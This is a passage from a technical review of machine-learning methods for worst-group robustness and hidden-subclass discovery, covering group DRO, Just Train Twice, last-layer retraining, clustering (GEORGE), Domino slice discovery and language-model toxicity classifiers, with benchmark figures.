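Ordinary training of the adapter raised both average and worst-group accuracy by 7 or 8 points and left the gap almost unchanged. The contrastive adapter narrowed the gap by a further 1.7 points, but 1.0 of those came from lower average accuracy and only 0.7 from higher worst-group accuracy. These results aren't comparable to the official Amazon scores, because they report worst-group accuracy instead of tenth-percentile accuracy, and averages above 90% suggest an easier task than predicting one of five star ratings.

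For satellite images, the most useful evidence is the experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier. Their CLIP-based model beat the other three by at least 5 points on later FMoW images from Africa. But it was also more accurate overall, so its accuracy on Africa was still 18 points below its average, compared with about 20 for the others. Wizwand lists higher average accuracy for a fine-tuned CLIP model (73.3%) and for WiSE-FT (74.8%), which averages the parameters of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. These entries don't show that the regional gap narrowed, because they omit worst-region accuracy and don't make clear whether the images came from the later years.

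Pretraining didn't eliminate the gaps in the original benchmark either, since the baselines that showed them were already pretrained. The image models for FMoW started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and the text models started from a version of BERT. In WILDS 2.0, further pretraining on unlabelled comments and reviews didn't help. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that BERT's original training text may already have resembled those comments and reviews.

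### Language models as toxicity classifiers

Developers can now ask a general language model whether a comment is toxic instead of training a classifier. No one appears to have published worst-group accuracy on the 16 official CivilComments groups for any frontier language model released in 2026. Two studies from 2025 report accuracy by identity group on other datasets, but newer models have since replaced most of those they tested.

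*ModelCitizens* (2025) compares general language models with dedicated moderation tools. Perspective API had the lowest average accuracy of the dedicated tools, at 58.6%. It is a public toxicity classifier from the Google team that created the original CivilComments dataset. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini were the best of the existing models, although neither company had trained its model specifically for moderation. Most models did very poorly on toxicity directed at Jewish and Latino people.

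The study also fine-tuned two open models on its own data. One, based on Google's Gemma 3, improved on the original by 9.5%. The other, based on Meta's Llama, still had its lowest accuracy on the Jewish and Latino groups, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini beat the Llama-based model on comments about Latino and Black people. Training on more relevant data thus raised overall accuracy but did not eliminate the accuracy gaps between groups.

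In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), accuracy at detecting toxicity ranged from 41% to 100% across models and target groups. Part of that range may be noise, since extreme scores are most likely in small groups. Who wrote the text may also matter, since models were 20% more accurate on examples written by GPT-3 than on those written by people. A group with more machine-written examples could therefore look easier than it is.

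But noise alone wouldn't make different models fail on the same groups unless the test examples for those groups happened to be unusually hard. The rank correlation of group accuracies was 0.89 between GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and 0.87 between o4-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The models may have learned similar associations from similar text, or the labels for some groups may be more disputable. Either way, switching between these models would often leave the same groups with the lowest accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step helped very little. The highest overall accuracy, 79%, came from a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019.

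## Training with few or no group labels

Group DRO and subsampling both need a group label on every training example. For CivilComments, people have to read each comment and record every identity it mentions. A speech recognition service may never get such labels, because most users don't tell it their race or first language. Its developers may also not know which groups to ask about.

A model's losses can partly replace group labels. If a model does worse on a small group, that group's examples will be overrepresented among those with the highest loss. A developer can give these high-loss examples more weight in training without knowing which group they belong to.

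### Optimizing the highest losses

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, turned this idea into a guarantee. They assume that users come from several groups, but that the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group or how many groups there are. The developer chooses only α, the share of the smallest group that the model should protect. Training then minimizes the worst-case loss over a ball of distributions around the training distribution *P*, with radius

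$$r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right)^2$$

The distance is the chi-square divergence, $\mathbb{E}_P[(dQ/dP - 1)^2]$, where $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which a distribution *Q* changes the weight of an example. For α below one half, the ball contains the distribution of every group that makes up at least α of the data, so no such group can have an expected loss above the worst-case loss over the ball, even if nobody has identified the group.

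The worst-case loss has a form that is easier to minimize:

$$\min_{\eta} \Big\{ C \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta) - \eta)_+^2\big]} + \eta \Big\}$$

The constant *C* grows as α shrinks. In practice, the developer picks a threshold η, trains the model to minimize the average squared excess of the loss over η, and then repeats this with other thresholds. Examples with a loss below η have no influence, and the others are weighted in proportion to their excess, whereas CVaR weights all the examples in the tail equally. With η = 1, a loss of 3 gets four times the weight of a loss of 1.5.

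Hashimoto and colleagues' method works best when losses differ much more between groups than within them. Suppose 90% of users need the answer −1, 10% need the answer 1, and the model must give everyone the same number. If the loss is the distance from the right answer, ERM predicts −1, which leaves the minority with a loss of 2. Their method predicts a number close to 0, which gives both groups a loss of about 1.

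It fails when the highest losses come from something other than a neglected group, such as wrong labels. Suppose a model assigns the true answer a probability of 95% on a mislabelled example. The recorded label gets only 5%, so the loss is 3.0. On a minority example where the model assigns 50% to each of two labels, the loss is 0.69. With η = 0.5, the mislabelled example gets 13 times the weight of the minority example. As the model becomes more confident in the true answer, its loss on the wrong label rises further.

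The ball is also larger than necessary, which makes this worse. To protect a group with 10% of the data, the formula gives a radius of 81, although a radius of 9 would let the opponent put all its weight on that group. With a radius of 81, the opponent can put all its weight on the worst 1.2% of examples, all of which could be mislabelled.

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noise or an adversary can produce high-loss examples that resemble a minority, though they didn't measure the effect. They also advise against using the method for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

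### How a gap can grow as users leave

They had a further reason to worry about average loss. People who get poor results from a service may stop using it, which leaves fewer examples from their group when the company next retrains its model. Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group *k* in round *t*, $R_k$ their loss, ν the fraction who stay at a given loss, and $b_k$ the number who join each round. Then

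$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\, \nu(R_k) + b_k$$

If the fraction of a group's users who leave each round equals the model's error rate on that group, the group's size settles at $b_k$, the number of new users it gains each round, divided by that error rate. If 1,000 people join each group every round, a group with 5% error settles at 20,000 users and a group with 50% error at 2,000.

The gap can also arise between groups that start with equal sizes and equal losses. Suppose the correct answer is −1 for one group and 1 for another, the loss is the squared error, and a group with loss $R$ keeps a fraction $e^{-R}$ of its users each round. When the groups are the same size, ERM predicts 0, and both have a loss of 1. If chance raises the first group's share to 51%, the prediction moves to −0.02. The first group then has a slightly lower loss and keeps more of its users, so its share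 rises to 51.1% in the next round. While its share's excess over 50% is small, that excess doubles about every seven rounds.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a similar process with a linear classifier that began with high accuracy on both groups. Under ERM, accuracy for the group that fell behind usually dropped sharply after about 300 rounds. With their method, it stayed at about 80%.

They also ran an experiment with 1,000 crowdworkers. They trained simple autocomplete models on tweets in African American English and Standard American English, varying the mix of dialects and the training method. Each worker copied ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one model, then rated the model and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two groups of users would change over time.

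For African American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 out of 5 with ERM to 4.0 with their method, and the share of users who would stay rose from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the other dialect. If those retention rates stayed constant, the African American English group would settle at twice as many users with their method as with ERM. But the researchers assigned the dialects, so the workers may not have spoken the one they typed, and nobody left a service. The experiment supports the link between training method and satisfaction better than it supports the predicted long-term effect.

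### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, also give more weight to examples that a model gets wrong, but they choose those examples only once. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

1. Train a first model with ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These are the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each of these examples many times and every other example once.
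4. Train a second model on the new set with ERM.

JTT assumes that the first model learns the common groups before the rare ones, so the length of that model's training matters. Its errors are less informative about the groups if it trains too briefly, and if it trains for too long, it memorizes the rare examples and no errors remain. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes, and less well with much shorter or longer training.

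The table compares worst-group test accuracy for four methods. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss over a fixed fraction of individual examples, those with the highest loss, so it resembles Hashimoto and colleagues' method.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
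| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. The share ranged from about half on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. In the WILDS experiments, however, sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often was enough to reach 69.2% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, which makes JTT's result there less impressive. JTT also lowered average accuracy, most on CelebA, where it fell from 95.6% to 88.0%, compared with 92.9% for group DRO.

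Afterwards, Liu and colleagues used the training set's group labels to see what the error sets contained. The next table covers the group where ERM was least accurate.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of the training data | Its share of the error set | Proportion of the group in the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
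| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

The error sets contained most of the worst group but also many other examples. On Waterbirds, the reported figures imply an error set of about 260 images. Roughly 19% were waterbirds on land and 27% were landbirds on water, so nearly half came from the two groups that break the correlation. Most of the rest were waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are less common than landbirds overall.

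When Liu and colleagues removed those extra waterbirds from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86.0%. JTT therefore seems to work mainly by changing the balance between groups, and it matters little which images from each group it repeats. On MultiNLI, the error set contained about 30% of the training data, so it changed that balance much less.

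CVaR DRO did worse partly because it recalculates which examples have the highest loss at every step. On Waterbirds, JTT consistently gave extra weight to nearly 90% of the waterbirds on land, while CVaR DRO sometimes gave it to as few as 20%. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues updated JTT's error set every 10 passes, 72.1% when they updated it every 20, and 88.6% when they updated it every 50.

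Wrong labels are still a problem when the error set is fixed. The first model's predictions are likely to differ from many of the wrong labels, so JTT will add those examples to the error set and repeat them when it trains the second model.

### Retraining only the last layer

Most of a neural network's layers turn an input into features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each label. A model that fails on waterbirds on land might have no feature for the bird, or it might have one but give more weight to the background.

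Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested the second possibility with deep feature reweighting (DFR). They train a network with ERM, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. This set needs group labels, but it comes from the validation data, so the training data don't need them. Fitting the new layer is ordinary logistic regression and takes little time.

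On Waterbirds, the small set has about 500 images, while the network produces 2,048 features. To limit overfitting, Kirichenko and colleagues penalize the absolute values of the weights, which sets many to zero. They also fit the layer ten times on different balanced samples and average the results.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
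|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR roughly matched group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, but group DRO used the validation set only to choose settings, while DFR also trained on it. DFR's small set of about 500 images, split evenly among the groups, has around 125 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the whole training set has.

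The new layer does worse if its balanced sample comes from the training data, with worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on Waterbirds, 80.7% on CelebA, 71.5% on MultiNLI and 58.0% on CivilComments. This is probably because the network had already memorized the rare training examples, so their features looked better than those of new examples. When Kirichenko and colleagues kept the smallest groups out of the first stage and used them only for the last layer, accuracy rose to 89.0% on CelebA and 66.5% on CivilComments.

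### Whether ERM had learned the core features

DFR can't create new features, so its success suggests that the network already had useful ones. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then testing them on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
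|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land could recognize the birds when the background was removed. A network's score for a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A strong background score could therefore outweigh a correct bird score. A new last layer can reduce the background's contribution.

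This is good evidence that the features were present, but weaker evidence that ERM learned them from Waterbirds. The networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which already contain a lot of information about birds. A new last layer on top of those features reached 88.7% without any fine-tuning of the features on Waterbirds. Without ImageNet pretraining, DFR reached only 53.9%, because 4,795 images aren't enough to learn good features from scratch.

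CelebA supports the claim better. Without pretraining, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8%, and DFR raised it to 85.0%. In another experiment without pretraining, a small network classified digits whose color matched the label 99.5% of the time. Replacing the network's last layer raised its worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%.

A network can score well after retraining even if it hadn't learned the core feature beforehand. In one test, the top half of each image showed a 0 or a 1 and the bottom half showed a coat or a dress. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the digits alone, then fitted a new last layer to classify the clothes. It was right 92.1% of the time, so features learned for digits also worked for clothing. A network trained on both halves did about as well when the digit always matched the clothing in the training images. When 1% or 5% of those images broke the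 match, the network trained on both halves did better than the one trained on digits alone, which is stronger evidence that it had learned something about the clothes.

### The labels that remain in the validation set

JTT and CVaR DRO use no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues chose the settings for both by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. The next table shows the results of choosing by average accuracy instead. It includes Learning from Failure (LfF), an earlier method that trains two models side by side and upweights examples on which the first has high loss.

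| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

JTT did worse without group labels than ERM did with them. Average accuracy was higher with longer training and weaker penalties, the conditions in which upweighting stops working.

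A few group labels can be enough for choosing settings. On Waterbirds, JTT still reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy when Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to 119 images, but only 76.0% when they used half that many. If the smaller sets kept the same mix as the test set, the first had about 13 waterbirds on land and the second about 7. With 7 images, one extra mistake changes the group's measured accuracy by 14 points, so the choice of settings depends partly on chance. On CelebA, JTT reached 82.2% with a twentieth of the validation set, which was still 993 images.

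The developer also has to know which groups to label. Labeling the validation set by background won't help them detect that a model depends on the photographer's watermark.

### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues tested how well such methods do when neither the training data nor the validation data has group labels. Their benchmark compares 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 combinations of settings, then repeated the best one with three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models in total.

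They distinguish four kinds of subpopulation shift, which often occur together. The basis is a decomposition of a classifier's prediction for an input with core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes *a*:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, the second is the evidence from the attributes, and the third is how common the label is. In Waterbirds, landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by about 62 to 1. If birds of the same type look the same on average whatever the background, the last two factors together favour "landbird" by 62 to 1 for any bird on land. To outweigh this, the core features must favour "waterbird" by more than 62 to 1.

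Yang and colleagues then tested whether balancing the data helped more when training the features or the last layer. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, averaged over the datasets where each kind of shift dominated.

| Shift | Meaning | Balanced features | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute predicts the label in training but not in testing | −0.3 | +8.1 |
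| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare in training | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare in training | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | Some test attributes are absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

This limits Kirichenko and colleagues' conclusion. ERM's features seem good enough when the problem is a spurious correlation or a rare label, but retraining the last layer gave no benefit when an attribute was rare or absent. In the wider comparison of methods, gains were consistent for spurious correlations and rare labels, small for rare attributes and absent for attributes missing from the training data.

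Without group labels, DFR balances the classes instead of the groups. It had the highest mean worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets, at 66.2%, compared with 59.9% for ERM. But the whole gain came from Waterbirds, CelebA and two collections of chest X-rays. On the other eight datasets, DFR was about half a point worse than ERM on average. Its 89.0% on Waterbirds may also be partly due to the validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. If the last layer was trained on those images, it didn't need group labels to avoid relying on the background.

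JTT averaged 60.1%, almost the same as ERM. It was 2 points better than ERM on Waterbirds, but 9 points worse on CelebA and 12 worse on CivilComments. CVaR DRO and LfF were worse than ERM on average, at 57.8% and 52.9%. The large gains in the JTT paper therefore depended heavily on using group labels to choose settings, although differences in tuning between the two papers may also explain part of the difference in results.

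Developers without group labels can still decide when to stop training by using worst-class accuracy, which on average serves the worst group better than using average accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared several stopping rules on six datasets with the best possible stopping point for the worst group. Stopping at the highest average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lowered it by only 1.8. The difference was largest on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where the reductions were 30.9 and 0.4 points. On CelebA, however, using worst-class accuracy still lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.0 points, because blond men and blond women are in the same class.

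The trade-off described earlier between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision appeared across the trained models, and several other measures also conflicted with worst-group accuracy. But accuracy averaged equally over the groups tended to rise with worst-group accuracy.

Starting with better features helped more consistently. When Yang and colleagues pretrained image models on larger and more diverse datasets instead of the usual ImageNet, worst-group accuracy improved.

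### Methods from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods try to improve the features, the last layer or both. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a short period of ERM training. It then compares each training example's features with the average features of its own class and the other class. The half of the examples that fit their own class least clearly form one artificial group, and the rest form another. Further training penalizes differences in loss between the two groups. Finally, ProME fits a new last layer to several saved versions of the network and keeps the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

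ProME's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The first two figures are within a point of DFR's. The CivilComments figure, measured over the standard 16 groups, is more than 8 points above DFR's and 6.5 points above the best earlier result that Wang and colleagues list. But they took the earlier results from other papers instead of rerunning the methods, so differences in training may explain some of the gain.

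Their own controlled comparison gives little support to the new way of forming groups. Taking the halves from the network being trained, instead of from a separate fixed network, raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0% to 78.9% before they fitted a new last layer. Afterward, the two versions were nearly equal, at 90.3% and 90.6%. ProME also needs group labels on the validation data, both to fit the last layer and to choose the final model.

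*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps the group labels in training and adds a penalty to a worst-group loss. For example, its method, SCER, compares the average features of waterbirds on land and on water to estimate which direction in the features represents the background. It compares waterbirds and landbirds on the same background to find the direction that represents the bird. The penalty discourages the last layer from using the background direction and encourages it to use the bird direction.

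Their results cover MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, and a version of ColorMNIST with a weaker correlation than in the digits described above. Two other recent methods are PDE, which starts training on a small part of the data and gradually adds more, and ElRep, which penalizes large features in the final layer.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
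| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% | 30.9% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 72.9% |
| ElRep | 88.8% | 91.4% | 72.1% | 46.5% |
| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% | 86.7% | 73.6% |

PDE and ElRep beat group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two most popular benchmarks, but did worse than ERM on MetaShift. Tuning could explain part of this reversal, because their Waterbirds and CelebA scores come from the papers that introduced them or from later work by the same teams, while Park and colleagues ran them on the other two datasets.

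SCER had the highest worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, tied with ElRep on CelebA. But it led group DRO by only 1.1 points on MetaShift and 0.5 on ColorMNIST. Its largest lead, 12.6 points on Waterbirds, depends on a weak baseline. Group DRO scored 78.6% in this comparison but 91.4% in the comparisons by Liu and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues, slightly above SCER's 91.2%.

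## Finding failing groups that nobody has named

Researchers judged these training methods on groups they had already named, such as blond men or waterbirds on land. A model can also fail on a group that nobody has thought to label. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied this problem in X-rays. A single label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and need different treatment. They call the presence of such unrecognized subclasses hidden stratification, and a model may do much worse on these subclasses than its overall score suggests.

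### Unlabelled subclasses in X-rays

Their most worrying example is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. It was trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain.

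In the table, AUC is the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Positive predictive value is the medical term for precision.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | – |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. Those patients were already receiving treatment, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. The overall score therefore mostly reflects the patients for whom detection matters least. (The AUCs don't quite fit together. If both subclasses were compared with the same X-rays of patients without the condition, the overall figure should be about 0.91.)

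The radiologist found this failure by inspecting errors, which works only if the inspector notices a pattern. Another approach is to list the subclasses in advance and label them in the test set. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. The detector found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. By these figures, it missed about 12 fractures, and about 7 of them were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the cases. This approach can't reveal a failure in a subclass that nobody listed.

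### Clustering a model's internal features

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find subclasses automatically. They grouped the examples of each class into clusters, using the features that a network computes just before its final prediction, and compared a cluster with a high error rate to one with a low error rate. For pneumothorax, 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster had a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A doctor looking at both clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the difference.

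The same procedure failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. The model was much better at recognizing abnormal X-rays with metal hardware (AUC 0.98) than those with degenerative disease (0.76). But a doctor would have learned little from comparing the clusters, since hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%.

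Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, turned clustering into a training method called GEORGE. It has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the ordinary class labels.
2. Compute the network's features for each training example and compress them to a few dimensions.
3. Divide each class into clusters, and treat every cluster as a group.
4. Train a new network with group DRO on those groups.

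Standard clustering algorithms often merged small clusters into larger ones, which is a serious flaw when the failing group is rare. Sohoni and colleagues therefore split the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and discarded those that weren't well separated from the others. They also chose the number of clusters automatically.

It makes sense to look for failing groups in a network's features because its predictions depend only on them. Two subclasses of the same class with identical feature distributions must therefore have the same accuracy. If accuracy is 95% on one subclass and 60% on another, the region of feature space where the network predicts the right label contains 95% of the first and only 60% of the second. The wider the accuracy gap, the more the two distributions must differ, though the subclasses need not form distinct clusters.

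*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects to this approach because training encourages a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how hospitals take X-rays. The network's features may therefore not show that variation. But variation that the network ignored completely couldn't cause a gap in accuracy. The more realistic problem is variation that leaves a trace in the features strong enough to cause errors but too weak to form a cluster.

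### How well the clusters matched

Sohoni and colleagues compared GEORGE's clusters with subclasses that people had labelled. The table shows the cluster that best matched each subclass. The skin images come from a task of classifying lesions as benign or malignant, and many of the benign images happen to contain a brightly coloured patch.

| Subclass | Its share of its class | Its share of the cluster | Proportion of the subclass in the cluster |
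|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Benign lesions without a patch | 48% | 99% | 59% |

On Waterbirds, these figures imply a cluster of about 270 waterbirds, made up of 51 of the 56 on land and about 220 on water. Just Train Twice's error set isolated the waterbirds on land about as well.

Accuracy on the worst cluster fell between average accuracy and accuracy on the true worst group. With ERM on Waterbirds, accuracy was 97.3% on average, 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the worst true group. On CelebA, the figures were 95.7%, 56.7% and 40.3%. An auditor with no group labels would have learned that something was wrong but underestimated how bad it was. The worst CelebA cluster would also have been hard to interpret, because about 86% of the people in it were blond women. It seems to have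 grouped blond people who were hard for the network to classify, regardless of gender.

GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2%, which is a little under half of the way to the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues got from group DRO with the true groups. On CelebA, GEORGE raised it from 40.3% to 53.7%, compared with 89.3% with the true groups. Sohoni and colleagues also report a gain of 22 points on Waterbirds, but for that result they used the evenly split validation set to choose when to stop training. A developer who doesn't know the groups couldn't create such a set on purpose.

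Sohoni and colleagues got much better results on CelebA when they clustered features from BiT, a network pretrained on a much larger image collection. The cluster that best matched the blond men was 93% blond men and contained 68% of them, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. But BiT's features gave worse results than the original ones on the other datasets, and a developer without group labels can't reliably tell which features will work.

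GEORGE also found a subclass that its users hadn't been looking for. In 70% of training runs, it divided the benign lesions without a patch into separate clusters. In one of these, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in each of the others. The ERM model's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 with only the benign images that had no patch, and 0.875 with only those that showed lesions that had needed a biopsy. Training on the clusters didn't help, as the last two figures became 0.912 and 0.876. Group DRO with the true subclasses did no better, so these lesions may be harder to tell apart from malignant ones.

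### Slice discovery with text descriptions

A cluster is more useful if somebody can say what its examples have in common. Slice discovery is the search for groups, or slices, that have a high error rate and share a recognizable feature. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presented a method that also proposes a description of each slice.

Domino first converts every image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It uses a model such as CLIP, which embeds images and phrases in the same space, so the embedding of a photograph of a bird in flight is close to that of the phrase "flying bird".

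It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each example came from one of several unknown slices. Each slice has its own typical embedding, mix of correct labels and mix of predictions. For example *i*, let $z_i$ be the embedding, $y_i$ the correct label and $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction. Domino chooses the slices $S_j$ that maximize

$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

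The exponent γ controls how much weight Domino gives to the classifier's errors. At γ = 0, Domino ignores the labels and predictions and groups images only by what they show. With a very large γ, it groups them only by type of error, for example by putting all false positives together. Values in between favour slices of similar-looking images that the classifier gets wrong in the same way.

To describe a slice, Domino averages the slice's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. The difference represents what sets the slice apart from the rest of that class. Domino compares this difference with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest match. If a bird detector kept reporting birds in pictures of empty sky, a good description would be "sky".

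### Recovering planted failures

Testing such a method is difficult because nobody has a full list of a real model's failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore created 1,235 test cases with known slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made some slices rare in training, gave others wrong labels, and correlated others with the label. Some test cases used trained classifiers, and the rest used simulated predictions. In the simulated cases, errors outside the known slice were random, so there was probably no other real slice to find.

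Domino recovered the planted slice in only 36% of cases, though earlier methods recovered it in at most 23%. The scoring was also generous, because it used only the ten examples that best fit each discovered slice and counted whichever slice came closest to the planted one. A real user would have to go through all of the slices without knowing which to believe.

Embeddings from outside the classifier usually worked better than its own features. For trained classifiers on photographs, CLIP embeddings raised the share of those ten examples that belonged to the planted slice by nearly 15 points. BiT, which doesn't use text, did just as well on these classifiers, and CLIP beat it, by 9 points, only when the predictions were simulated. The main advantage of embeddings trained on text may therefore be that they make it possible to describe the slices in words.

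The classifier's own features were much more competitive when the slice involved a spurious correlation. This makes sense because a classifier that relies on chest drains must represent them somehow. With CLIP-style embeddings, just grouping examples by their correct and predicted labels beat Domino's mixture model on these slices. If a pneumothorax detector relies on drains, most of the cases it misses will have no drain, so a list of missed cases is close to the right slice.

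On photographs, Domino's top description matched the planted slice's name or a synonym in 35% of cases with rare slices, 41% with correlated ones and 39% with mislabelled ones. The right name was among its top ten in about half of cases or slightly more. Domino takes its descriptions from a supplied list of phrases, so it can't name a failure that isn't on the list.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

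Most users would look at a slice and decide for themselves what the problem is. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether users get it right. They trained a small image network to detect objects in everyday photographs, without planting any failures. They then showed slices of 20 photographs to 15 computer science students with experience in machine learning. Some slices came from Domino, some from another method, PlaneSpot, and some were random collections of the network's errors.

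For each slice, the students described a group they thought the network did poorly on, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers used CLIP to rank candidate photographs, looked for up to 40 that matched the description, and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for that type of object in general.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
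|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino's lead over random errors is statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's isn't. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong. A company that acted on one of those might collect thousands of photographs of a situation that the network already handled as well as any other.

The students found slices from both methods easier to describe than random errors. But descriptions that matched more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods. Earlier evaluations had often treated a clear common theme as evidence that a slice was real.

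Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a network detects 70% of giraffes, whether or not they are behind a fence. Among 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences, it will miss about 60. An algorithm that rewards both similarity and errors could return 20 of those 60. All 20 would show a missed giraffe behind a fence, even though the fences didn't cause the misses. This is another version of the bias that comes from picking the lowest of many group accuracies, except that here the algorithm also picks the examples within the group.

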